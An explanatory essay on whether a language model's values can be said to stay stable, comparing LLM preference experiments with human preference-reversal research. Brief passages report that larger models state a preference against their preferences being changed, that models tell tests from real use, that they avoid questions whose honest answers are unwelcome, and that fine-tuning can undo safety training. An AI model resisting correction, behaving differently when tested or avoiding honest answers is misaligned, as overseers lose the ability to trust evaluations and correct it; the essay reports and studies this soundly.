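# Whether a language model's values can be said to stay the same over time

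## Preferences, values and the question of whether they stayed the same

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. People use such models to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on their behalf. Researchers have begun to measure which outcomes the models pick when given a choice, such as between a death averted and a sum of money, or between a cure for a disease and more computing power for an AI. They call these choices the model's preferences, and they call the broader priorities that would explain many of them its values. Anyone who relies on a model may want to know whether its values stay the same over time. That question assumes that the model has definite values at each moment, and researchers disagree about whether current models do.

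Suppose someone asks a model whether it would prefer a crash in the American housing market or a cyberattack that cripples the internet for a week. The model picks the cyberattack when asked directly, but picks the crash when asked to make the same choice while writing a Reddit post. A year later, the same person asks both questions again and gets the same answers. The model's values seem not to have changed, but it is hard to say what those values are. If the model has no ranking of the two outcomes that holds across tasks, perhaps it had no values on the matter that could have changed.

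The answers in this case and the later retest are hypothetical, but the two outcomes and the sensitivity to the writing task come from a real experiment, reported in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026). Five language models chose between fifty outcomes, two at a time, in five settings: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a script for a video blog. The Reddit prompt began with the line "You are writing a Reddit post", followed by the two options and an instruction to argue a position in such a post and declare a preference. In the bare setting there was no opening line, and the models only had to compare the options and give a preference. Each model judged all 1,225 possible pairs twenty times per setting, ten times in each order.

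In the Reddit setting, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved debts and a housing crash up its ranking. The clearest reversal between two specific outcomes came in the school essay setting. In that setting, for six of seven world regions, Claude ranked stopping an AI from copying and modifying itself above averting one death in the region. It did so for two regions in the video script setting and for none in the other three settings. Trhlik and colleagues call their results a snapshot in time, so whether they would hold a year later is an open question.

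### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a network of simple processing units, joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights whenever the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text written by people who agree about very little. Developers then train it further, often on sample conversations and people's ratings of its replies, until it responds as a helpful assistant. That assistant is a persona, a character the model plays unless its instructions call for another. In the Reddit case, nobody told the model to play another character. Only the task differed, which is why Trhlik and colleagues varied tasks rather than characters.

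Once training ends, the weights normally stay the same while people use the model. The context, meaning everything the model receives before it answers, varies from one use to the next. It includes instructions, the task, the conversation so far and any stored memory. A question inside a Reddit assignment is therefore a different input from the same question alone. The bare question is also a context. Trhlik and colleagues examined the reasoning that models wrote out before choosing, and found that the bare question led to a formal, essay-like style with more hedging than any other setting. So there is no obvious reason to treat the bare answer as the model's real opinion and the Reddit answer as a distortion of it.

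Chance also affects a model's answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one of them, a process called sampling. A parameter called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely continuation. Two single answers may therefore differ only by chance, and a question must be repeated to tell a real difference from a random one. Trhlik and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on one of their models, Llama-3.3-70B, by having it rank fifteen countries at several temperatures. The average correlation with the rankings at the original temperature was at least 0.976, where 1 would mean an identical order. Sampling noise was therefore far too small to explain the differences between settings.

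### Preference, completeness, transitivity and utility

*Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which someone prefers X to Y. Philosophers dispute whether a machine can have one. Those who take preferences to be states of mind group machines with plants and institutions, which may appear to make choices but have no minds. Functionalists hold that a preference is whatever plays the right role in weighing options and prompting action, so on their view a machine might have one. The experiments on language models can proceed without settling this dispute, because they need "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose one option over another.

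In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured such dispositions with forced choices. The model reads two descriptions of the world, A and B, and must reply with one letter. This reply is a stated preference, and it may differ from the model's revealed preference, which is what the model chooses when it must then act on the choice.

The outcomes that Trhlik and colleagues used include saving 100 dogs, saving 100 cats and saving 100 bees. A model's preferences over these three form a ranking only if they are complete and transitive. They are *complete* if, for every pair, the model either prefers one option or is indifferent between them. They are *transitive* if a model that prefers dogs to cats, and cats to bees, also prefers dogs to bees. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences with both properties coherent. If preferences over a short list like this one are coherent,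 each option can have a *utility*, a number that is higher for the preferred option in any pair. Dogs could have a utility of 3, cats 2 and bees 1, but 50, 2 and 1 would work equally well because only the order matters at this stage.

Suppose the model now prefers bees to dogs, but still prefers dogs to cats and cats to bees. No set of utilities can represent these preferences, because dogs would need a higher utility than cats, cats a higher utility than bees, and bees a higher utility than dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the problem with such a cycle using a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. Starting with A, she pays a dealer to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She ends up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can repeat the same trades.

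Preferences can be incomplete in more than one way, and the difference matters for the opening case. A person who has never compared dogs with bees may have a ranking that a little reflection would uncover. Or she might arrive at any of several rankings, and nothing about her now determines which. A model in the second situation would still answer "A" or "B" if the question allowed nothing else, and the phrasing or the task might affect which one it chose. Psychologists call a preference that forms during answering a "constructed preference".

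Real answers are seldom perfectly consistent, so Mazeika and colleagues recorded probabilities. They asked each question with the options in both orders, so that a habit of answering "A" would not pass for a preference, and counted how often each outcome won. They then fitted a utility model, a set of numbers chosen to predict these frequencies. In their version every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which stands for how much its utility fluctuates from one occasion to the next. The probability of choosing x over y is

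P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If saving dogs has an average of 1, saving cats an average of 0, and each a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose the dogs about 84 per cent of the time. The better such numbers predict the choices, the more coherent the preferences.

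Numbers that fit a language model's answers to one set of questions well may not fit its answers to another. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a utility model of this type separately for each of their five settings, which gave five sets of numbers for every language model. If they had fitted all the answers together, they would have obtained a single set, and the variances would have absorbed the disagreement between settings. Being able to fit a utility model is therefore weak evidence that the answers reflect a single ranking.

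### From preferences to values

Values underlie preferences. Someone who would rather save dogs than bees, opposes battery farming and gives money to an animal hospital might do all three out of concern for suffering. That concern is a value, but the choices also depend on beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats changes in beliefs, values and tastes as distinct ways for a preference to change. Suppose a woman wants a load of firewood more than a crate of bricks because she expects a cold winter, then learns that her new house has central heating and wants the bricks instead. Her preference has reversed, but she cares about comfort as much as she did before. A choice can also stay the same while the reason for it changes. Repeated choices are therefore only indirect evidence about values, in both people and models.

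The model in the Reddit case receives no new information about house prices or cyberattacks, so a change in its beliefs about those outcomes seems a poor explanation for its different answers. It may, however, infer what kind of Reddit post the user wants. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate shifts in preference from shifts in the model's guess about the user's expectations. If that guess explains the difference, one steady priority, such as writing what suits the occasion, could produce both answers. That priority might be stable and still tell us very little about how the model would weigh a crash against a cyberattack if the decision were its own.

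### Three spans of time, and why people ask

"Over time" can mean at least three things for a language model. Within one conversation, the weights stay fixed but the context grows, so a model that has worked on a task for hours answers from a very different context than it had at the start. Across conversations, the context normally starts afresh, unless the system has a memory that saves notes and puts them back into the context later. What a user said in January can then affect a choice in March. Across updates, the weights change. A company may retrain a model and offer the new version under the same product name, and anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it, or train it further on their own material.

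These differences affect what the retest in the opening case could show. If the weights, context and sampling settings are all the same after a year, the probability of each answer is also the same, apart from small numerical differences between machines, so a match would be almost certain. If the developer had retrained the model in between, a match would be evidence about what survived the training.

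Whether a model's values stay the same matters in practice mostly because of safety testing. Developers test a model before release, and everyone who uses it afterwards depends on it still behaving as it did in the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. Models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to. For models with downloadable weights, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that harmful material in later fine-tuning can undo safety training. It recommends continuous monitoring after deployment, though copies become hard to trace once they spread.

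A model's values may vary between settings as well as over time. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that safety results from one setting give limited assurance about another. If a developer asks a model the same bare questions every month and gets the same answers, they have checked for value drift (a change in the model's values after deployment) in only one setting. The model may have been choosing differently all along when working on users' essays and posts.

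### What the question takes for granted

In philosophy of language, "The present king of France is bald" is a standard example of a sentence that assumes too much, since France has no king. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that the sentence is false, because part of what it asserts is that such a king exists. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that it is neither true nor false, because the question of whether the king is bald arises only if there is a king. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) sets out Strawson's view as follows: one sentence presupposes another if the second must be true whenever the first is either true or false.

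Presuppositions usually survive when a speaker denies a sentence or turns it into a question. "The king of France is not bald" and "Is the king of France bald?" both still seem to presuppose that France has a king. Verbs such as "stop" and "continue" carry presuppositions about the past. Someone who reports that a country has stopped stockpiling metals takes for granted that it used to stockpile them. Likewise, "the model has kept its values" and "the model's values have changed" are opposite claims, but both presuppose that the model had values in the first place.

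Suppose a language model had no values. On Russell's analysis, "the model has the same values as before" would be false, but that would be no reason to think anything had changed. A safety team that heard "no" and looked for the cause of a drift would be wasting its time. On Strawson's analysis, the question of whether the model's values had stayed the same would have no yes-or-no answer. The two accounts describe the failure differently, but they agree that a model can have the same values as before only if it had values then and has values now.

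It is unclear whether a model that gives one answer to bare questions and another for Reddit meets that condition. Its pattern is stable, with cyberattack as the answer in one setting and crash in the other, and one could choose to call that pattern its values, though this may sound like an evasion. People also choose differently when the same choice is presented in another form, and few conclude from this that people have no values.

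## Constructed preferences in human decision research

In the late 1960s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people gave most weight to the odds when choosing between two gambles, but to the sums of money when putting a price on one. They reasoned that they could design two bets so that the same person would choose one but put a higher price on the other. Researchers call this a preference reversal. It is the main experimental source of the idea that people often construct their preferences while answering.

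Preference reversals matter because theories of rational choice assume that equivalent ways of asking for a person's preferences will produce the same ranking, a principle called procedure invariance. Weight has this property, since a stone that is heavier than another on a pan balance is also heavier on a sliding scale. If preferences lack this property, it is hard to say which ranking is the person's own.

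### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with nearly equal expected value, meaning the average winnings over many plays. They called the safer bet in each pair the P bet, for probability, and the one with the larger prize the $ bet. In one pair, the P bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The $ bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

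In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They picked the P bet about half the time, but even then they usually put a higher price on the $ bet. Of the students, 127 (73 per cent) did this for every pair in which they had picked the P bet. The students rated their preferences as just as strong when their choices and prices conflicted as when the two were consistent, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

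In a further experiment, students named the most they would pay to play each bet, an amount that tends to be lower than a selling price. In another, fourteen students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. They made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third round.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
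|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the analysis | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Pairs of bets | 6 | 49 | 6 |
| Price requested | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
| Real play | No | No | Yes |
| Chose the P bet: share who priced the $ bet higher | 83% | 51% | 56% |
| Chose the $ bet: share who priced the P bet higher | 6% | 27% | 11% |

Could careless slips explain this? Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which every student has one true order and sometimes reports the opposite. Let p be the probability that a student truly prefers the P bet, r the probability of a slip when choosing and s the probability of a slip when pricing. The probability of choosing the P bet but pricing the $ bet higher is then

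p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s).

The student either prefers the P bet and slips when pricing, or prefers the $ bet and slips when choosing. The other three combinations of answers have similar formulas. Solving them for the first experiment gives p(1 − p) = 0.295, which is impossible, because p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25. It reaches 0.25 when p is one half, and the two kinds of reversal should then be equally common, but the expected kind made up 42.5 per cent of all responses and the opposite kind 3.1 per cent. Slips may have contributed to the reversals, but they cannot explain all of them.

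Economists were reluctant to accept this. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the finding was not a problem for economics. They listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including that the original experimenters were psychologists, whose presence might make people behave oddly. They added monetary incentives, let participants say that they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the tasks and had economists run the sessions. The reversals persisted, and were more frequent with incentives than without, although that comparison depends on how one counts reversals.

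Later teams raised the stakes further. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment in which the money lay on a desk in front of the participants. Reversals became somewhat rarer but persisted. Slovic and Lichtenstein had also run a version on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. For one typical pair of bets there, 87 per cent of the players who chose the P bet asked a higher price for the $ bet.

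### How choosing and pricing weigh the same facts

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that someone who prices an attractive bet starts with the prize, because it is already in dollars, and then adjusts downwards for the chance of losing, usually by too little. One student defended his price by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter replied that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, he admitted that he had not been thinking about the odds. Someone choosing between bets can instead compare odds with odds and prize with prize, and has no figure to start from.

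The 49 pairs of bets in the second experiment provide more direct evidence. Students chose the P bet 73 per cent of the time when the $ bet carried the larger possible loss, but 34 per cent of the time when the P bet did. The size of the losses made no such difference to their prices. The relative size of the prizes was related to the students' prices but hardly to their choices. It correlated at 0.55 with the number of students who priced the $ bet higher, and at −0.03 with the number who chose the P bet.

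Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, turned this into a general theory in which the weight of each attribute depends on the task. In an invented example, a P bet scores 9 for its odds and 3 for its prize, while a $ bet scores 3 and 8. If a person weights the odds at 0.6 and the prize at 0.4 when choosing, the P bet wins by 6.6 to 5.0. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 when pricing, the $ bet wins by 6.5 to 4.8. The bets and their scores are the same in both tasks, so the change in weights alone reverses the order.

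According to the prominence hypothesis, people give more weight to the more important attribute when they choose between options than when they match them, which means adjusting one option until it is as good as the other. Setting a price is a kind of matching. Researchers tested the hypothesis with two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67 per cent of participants picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing, and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives in only 4 per cent of cases. A government that consulted the public would therefore get opposite advice from the two methods.

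A second mechanism, compatibility, probably contributes to reversals between bets. People can easily translate a dollar prize into a dollar price, so the prize counts for more when they price a bet. Slovic describes an experiment that replaced some money prizes with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass, and reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. They would perhaps have fallen further if compatibility were the only cause. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) obtained data that did not fit the weighting theory. They proposed that a new way of asking changes how people combine odds and prizes, while the weights stay the same.

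A reversal could mean that choosing and pricing disagree, or that the person's choices run in a circle, like those of the stamp collector in the previous section. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to tell these apart, which Slovic's review also covers. They fixed a cash sum in advance and looked at people whose prices for the two bets fell on either side of it. These people also chose between the cash and each bet. Someone who priced the $ bet above the cash but chose the cash over the bet had overpriced it. Only 10 per cent of the reversals were circular choices, while overpricing of the $ bet accounted for nearly two thirds. "Overpricing" here means only that the price was too high by the standard of the person's own choices, not that the choices were the true preference and the price was a mistake.

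### Slovic's thesis

Slovic concluded that people often have no master list of preferences to consult, and work out an answer on the spot with whatever strategy the task suggests. He compared three views of values using a joke about baseball umpires, borrowed from Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. Values might similarly be like body temperature, which people report with some error. The second calls pitches as they are, and values might be like the multiplication table, which people simply know. The third says pitches are nothing until he calls them, which corresponds to people constructing their values when asked. Slovic thought the evidence best fitted the third view.

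Slovic applied the thesis to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, surgical treatments and environmental policies. It may not hold for familiar choices, such as how to take your coffee when you have drunk it black for thirty years. But it does extend to matters that people would describe as their values. In one experiment he cites, participants tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer, yet put a higher cash value on the computer. This reversal appeared in 41 per cent of respondents. The researchers had predicted it, reasoning that people look for reasons when they choose and find nobler ones for cleaner air, while computers have familiar prices.

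### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) gives reason to doubt that consistent answers show a person already held a value before being asked. In one experiment, 55 business students were shown six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student first said whether she would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of her social security number, then named the most she would pay. Some of these answers could lead to a real purchase.

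The digits had nothing to do with a keyboard's value, yet students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Although the students had little idea how much to offer, they agreed on how the items ranked. More than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and nearly all valued the highly rated wine above the ordinary one.

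Ariely and colleagues explain this by what they call imprinting. Suppose a student would accept any price between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the better one, and her digits are 25. At $25, she could say yes or no to either wine. If she happens to say yes to the ordinary wine, she sets a precedent, and she then has to value the better wine at more than $25 to be consistent. Her later answers are consistent with the first, so an observer who saw only the later ones would assume they came from a settled taste.

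Wine has a market price that people may partly remember, so the remaining experiments used less familiar goods, mostly an unpleasant high-pitched sound. In one experiment, 132 participants heard the sound for thirty seconds. One group then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, a second group considered the same question for 50 cents, and a third considered no price. Participants then named the payment they would need to hear sounds of different lengths. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60 cents. Both groups asked for more when the sound was longer, and their prices rose by about the same proportion. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds.

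In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the first figure participants saw affected the price they asked for more than the most recent one did. If they had taken the figures as hints about what a sound was worth, later figures should have counted as much as earlier ones. The 44 students saw three figures, each before a different sound, in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents or the reverse. For the third sound, those who had started at 90 cents and had just seen 10 asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started at 10 and had just seen 90 asked for 45.

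The pattern also appears when no money is involved. In a final experiment, participants said how long they would endure a noise to avoid drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar. The average limit was 82 seconds when the opening question had mentioned one minute of noise, and 162 seconds when it had mentioned three minutes. Both groups would endure the noise for longer to avoid a larger drink.

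So people can give consistent answers that build on an arbitrary starting point. Each group responded sensibly to changes in length or quantity, and only a comparison between groups with different starting figures revealed the arbitrary part. Most sessions lasted about 25 minutes, so they show that an arbitrary price can persist through repeated trials in one sitting, but not that it would persist until the following month.

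### Discovered and inherent preferences

Plott, whose own experiments had failed to remove the reversals, later defended a more hopeful view, the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have stable preferences but need practice and good incentives to find them, and their early answers are confused because the task is new. Some evidence supports him. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eliminated reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A later paper by one of these teams, *The preference reversal phenomenon* (Grether and Cox, 1996), compared the effects of such conditions inside and outside markets.

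Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the fourteen students from the roulette experiment and pressed them to reconsider their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once they understood how the experimenter could keep taking points from them through a series of trades. Two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true feelings. The nine who changed may have discovered what they had wanted all along, or they may equally have made up a consistent preference because someone was pressing them for one.

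Both views predict that people's answers will settle with practice, but they differ on where. People who are discovering a preference they already have should reach the same answer wherever they start and whatever route they take, while the answers of people who are constructing one should depend on both. In an experiment that bears on this, Ariely and colleagues had small groups of students bid for the right to be paid for hearing the unpleasant sound. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of a dollar. Over nine rounds the bids within each group drew closer together, but the 10-cent and one-dollar groups did not converge. For a sixty-second sound, the average bid was 67 cents in the 10-cent groups and $2.11 in the one-dollar groups.

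This means agreement in a market does not prove that people have discovered preferences they already had, since they may be copying one another's bids. It does not refute Plott, however, because nine rounds are not much practice, and people may have no settled price for hearing a noise while having firm views about their work or friends.

In 2008, the consumer behaviour researcher Itamar Simonson raised a different objection, arguing that the literature on construction had neglected inherent preferences, which are people's existing dispositions to like or dislike things they have not yet encountered. Someone who has never eaten an olive has no stored opinion of olives, but she may already be disposed to hate them. She would discover this disposition when she first ate one, and the wording of a survey would not have created it.

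Some of Ariely and colleagues' own results fit Simonson's argument. After one of the pricing experiments, the participants ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. Their social security numbers had strongly affected their prices but had no detectable effect on this ranking. They seem to have had a fairly definite dislike of the sound but no definite rate for converting it into dollars. But *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same researchers, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. How much of a preference is inherent probably differs from one object to the next, so there may be no general answer to whether preferences are constructed.

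### Variation in a stable pattern

A preference reversal can be very regular. In one interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose the P bet over the $ bet all three times. He priced the P bet at 400 points each time, and the $ bet at 500, 650 and 550. At his final prices, a dealer could exploit him as the stamp dealer exploited the collector, taking 150 points in each round of trades. No single ranking fits his answers, but anyone who had seen his first two sets of answers could have predicted the same reversal in the third.

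Personality psychologists faced the same puzzle on a larger scale, because people behave less consistently across situations than words like "aggressive" or "friendly" suggest. Some psychologists took this as a reason to doubt that personality traits exist. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued in 1995 that much of the variation is part of the personality. One child may lash out when other children tease him and stay calm when an adult scolds him, while another child does the reverse. The two could be equally aggressive on average, but each child's pattern of behaviour in particular situations tends to recur, and it distinguishes them better than the average does.

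Mischel and Shoda studied behaviour, and a stable pattern of behaviour is not necessarily a value. The child who lashes out when teased may regret it every time. Still, their finding shows that acting differently in different situations doesn't mean that nothing about a person stays the same.

### Three meanings of "constructed"

Researchers can mean quite different things when they call a preference constructed, and which meaning they intend affects whether the preference can stay the same over time.

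In the mildest sense of "constructed preferences", answers scatter around a fixed value. A person has a true price for the bet, and carelessness or mood pushes her reports up or down. Whether her value stayed the same over time then has a yes-or-no answer, which researchers can find by asking her many times on both occasions and comparing the averages. The 1971 data rule out noise alone as the explanation for reversals, because it would not push choices and prices in opposite directions so regularly. A mixed account remains possible, and Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by combining random choice with the effect of how the question is asked.

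"Constructed" can also mean that a fixed rule produces different answers in different contexts. The student with the three identical choices and Mischel and Shoda's children seem to fit this description. In these cases, the rule can stay the same over time. Checking whether it has would require repeating the whole range of situations at the later date, since a changed rule could still give the old answer in any one of them. Someone who asked for a choice in January and a price in June might report a change in preferences when there was none. But if the rule includes an effect of wording that the person would disown on reflection, it seems odd to call the rule her values, even if it stays the same.

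In the strongest sense of "constructed", no value exists until the person answers, and that answer then becomes a precedent for later ones. Ariely and colleagues' imprinting is an example. Before the first answer, there is no value that could change or stay the same. Afterwards the value can be stable even though its origin was an accident, perhaps because the person remembers the answer and wants to be consistent. If a researcher asks someone to price a sound in January and gets the same price in March, she may have found a real continuity that her first question created. The match would then be no evidence of what the person thought the sound was worth in December.

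## Evidence that preferences grow more coherent in more capable models

The students who named prices for keyboards and wine gave consistent answers, although an arbitrary number had set how high those prices were. Researchers can test a language model for the same kind of consistency by collecting many of its choices and checking whether one ranking accounts for them. If the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, it would make little sense to ask whether its ranking of them had changed since last year. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles are rare in large models, and rarer the more capable the model. Later experiments mostly support this for options that differ widely, but it is less certain for options that are close together.

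### One set of numbers for 500 outcomes

The experiment used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10 per cent, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. It tested 23 language models, of which 18 had downloadable weights and five, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were proprietary. The models compared the descriptions in pairs, answering the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" ten times with the pair in each order.

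Mazeika and colleagues asked each model about only roughly 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, because asking about all of them would have been expensive. They chose the pairs in rounds, favouring outcomes that had come up least often and pairs whose estimated utilities were close at that point.

They then fitted the utility model described earlier, known as a Thurstonian model after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It divides the difference between two average utilities by the square root of the summed variances, and Φ turns the result into a probability. The fitted model can also predict answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. Suppose a language model chooses the discovery of a new species over a kayak 84 per cent of the time, and a kayak over a coffee mug 69 per cent of the time. If every outcome has a variance of 0.5, the square root equals 1, so Φ applies directly to the difference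 in average utilities. Since Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(0.5) is 0.69, the species must have an average utility 1 above the kayak's, and the kayak 0.5 above the mug's. The species is therefore 1.5 above the mug, and because Φ(1.5) is 0.93, the language model should choose the species over the mug 93 per cent of the time.

If it usually chose the mug instead, its choices would form a circle, and no averages and variances could fit all three results.

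The researchers tested such predictions on pairs they had left out of the fitting. They counted a prediction as correct if the model had chosen the outcome with the higher utility in most of its answers. The predictions were correct for 92.0 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program that answered at random. On average, 90.3 per cent of GPT-4o's answers about a pair went to the same outcome. The random program scored 58.7 per cent on this measure, because twenty random answers seldom split evenly.

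### What rose with capability

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects. These scores had a correlation of 0.756 with how accurately the fitted utilities predicted choices not used to fit them. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of sets of three outcomes, but the rate was below 1 per cent in the largest models.

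Other results suggest that the fitted utilities reflect more than the order in which a model ranks outcomes. When an option was a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, the more capable models gave it a utility closer to the average utility of its possible results. The fitting procedure doesn't force this to happen. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the utility of each outcome. The probe did little better than chance on a Llama model with a billion weights, but nearly matched the fitted utilities on large models. The large networks therefore contain information about the ranking. This doesn't show that a model uses that information when choosing, because the probe may pick up something related, such as how good people generally consider an outcome.

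The evidence was weaker when models could answer freely. For example, when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, even the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would be reversed in the future, then fitted the utilities again. Larger models tended to rank these outcomes lower when the reversal involved a strong preference. This is a stated preference for keeping existing preferences, but the researchers did not take it as evidence that current models actively resist retraining.

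### Rewording, irrelevant text and the order of the options

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether superficial changes to their questions affected the utilities of two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the punctuation, rephrased the request and replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue. The utilities from the different versions correlated strongly. The researchers also placed the question after long extracts from a software repair task, and the utilities of the seven outcomes they tracked hardly changed as the extract grew in ten stages.

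These checks make it unlikely that the ranking comes from one peculiar prompt. But in all of them, the model still answers a direct question about which state of the world it prefers. None of them embeds the choice in a different task, as Trhlik and colleagues did with Reddit posts and school essays.

The order of the options sometimes affected the choice. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was option A. With $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it took the car in both. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by always picking A when the question doesn't let them state it directly. As evidence, they show that utilities fit the choices much better after averaging over the two orders, which turns a constant "A" into an even split.

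Averaging makes several different conditions look the same. An even split of ten votes each could come from a model that values the car at exactly $3,000, one that answers at random, or one that has no settled way of comparing cars with money. Changing the sum slightly could help separate these cases. A model that valued the car at exactly $3,000 should choose $3,100 over it, whereas one with no settled comparison might keep answering "A" for anything between $2,000 and $8,000. Three sums are too few to tell these models apart. This matters for completeness because a gap in the model's preferences would appear in the data as a tie. GPT-4o's high average decisiveness suggests that most pairs don't split evenly, but those that do may be the ones where a model's values are least definite.

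### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model can choose between descriptions of the world without having to act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 language models from ten providers carry out what they chose. In one experiment, each model saw two questions, gave the letter of the one it preferred to answer, and then answered it. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the other 20 to fit essays that the models had produced when they could write about anything. In another experiment, the options were work tasks from nine sectors of the economy, taken from the GDPval benchmark, and the model had to begin the task it picked. The researchers stopped the work early to save money, but the models did not know this would happen.

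The models clearly preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and professional and technical work to real estate. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. On the Quora set, cycles were rarer in the preferences of more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 across the 20 models. More capable models also had stronger preferences on both sets.

The result for cycles depends on how an experiment handles the order of the options. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and counted cycles without averaging each choice over both orders. Under this method, a model that always picks the first option appears to choose at random, and about a quarter of all triads form cycles. The 2025 experiment recorded this habit as indifference, but this method counts it as incoherence. The habit was extreme in some models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which favoured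 the first option by odds of 257 to 1 on the work tasks.

When the researchers left out models with a strong position bias, the Quora correlation weakened moderately, to −0.60 among 14 models. On the work tasks, the correlation was −0.25 among 13 models, and one at least that strong would arise by chance about 42 per cent of the time if there were no trend. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a trend, but the work tasks give no good evidence that more capable models have more consistent preferences about work, as opposed to being less swayed by position.

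Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because they consider intransitive choices incoherent whatever their cause. That seems right for someone who has to rely on the choices. But the cause matters when asking whether the model has a ranking of tasks at all, because a model could have one and still express it badly when the order of the options affects its choices.

More capable models also tend to be more recent, so newer training methods might explain the trend just as well as capability does. Preference cycles on the Quora set correlated about as strongly with release date (−0.69) as with the main capability index.

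### Newer models, and whether one ranking is enough

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility procedure on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted between 88.9 and 100 per cent of held-out choices, averaging 94.4 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B, with nine billion weights, averaged 93.6 per cent, slightly more than the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Small models now do almost as well as large ones, so the rise that Mazeika and colleagues saw may have levelled off, at least on this measure.

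Economic choices show a similar pattern. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) scored the transitivity of models' choices from 0 to 1. Qwen 3 8B had the lowest score, 0.957, while Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's frontier models scored 1.000.

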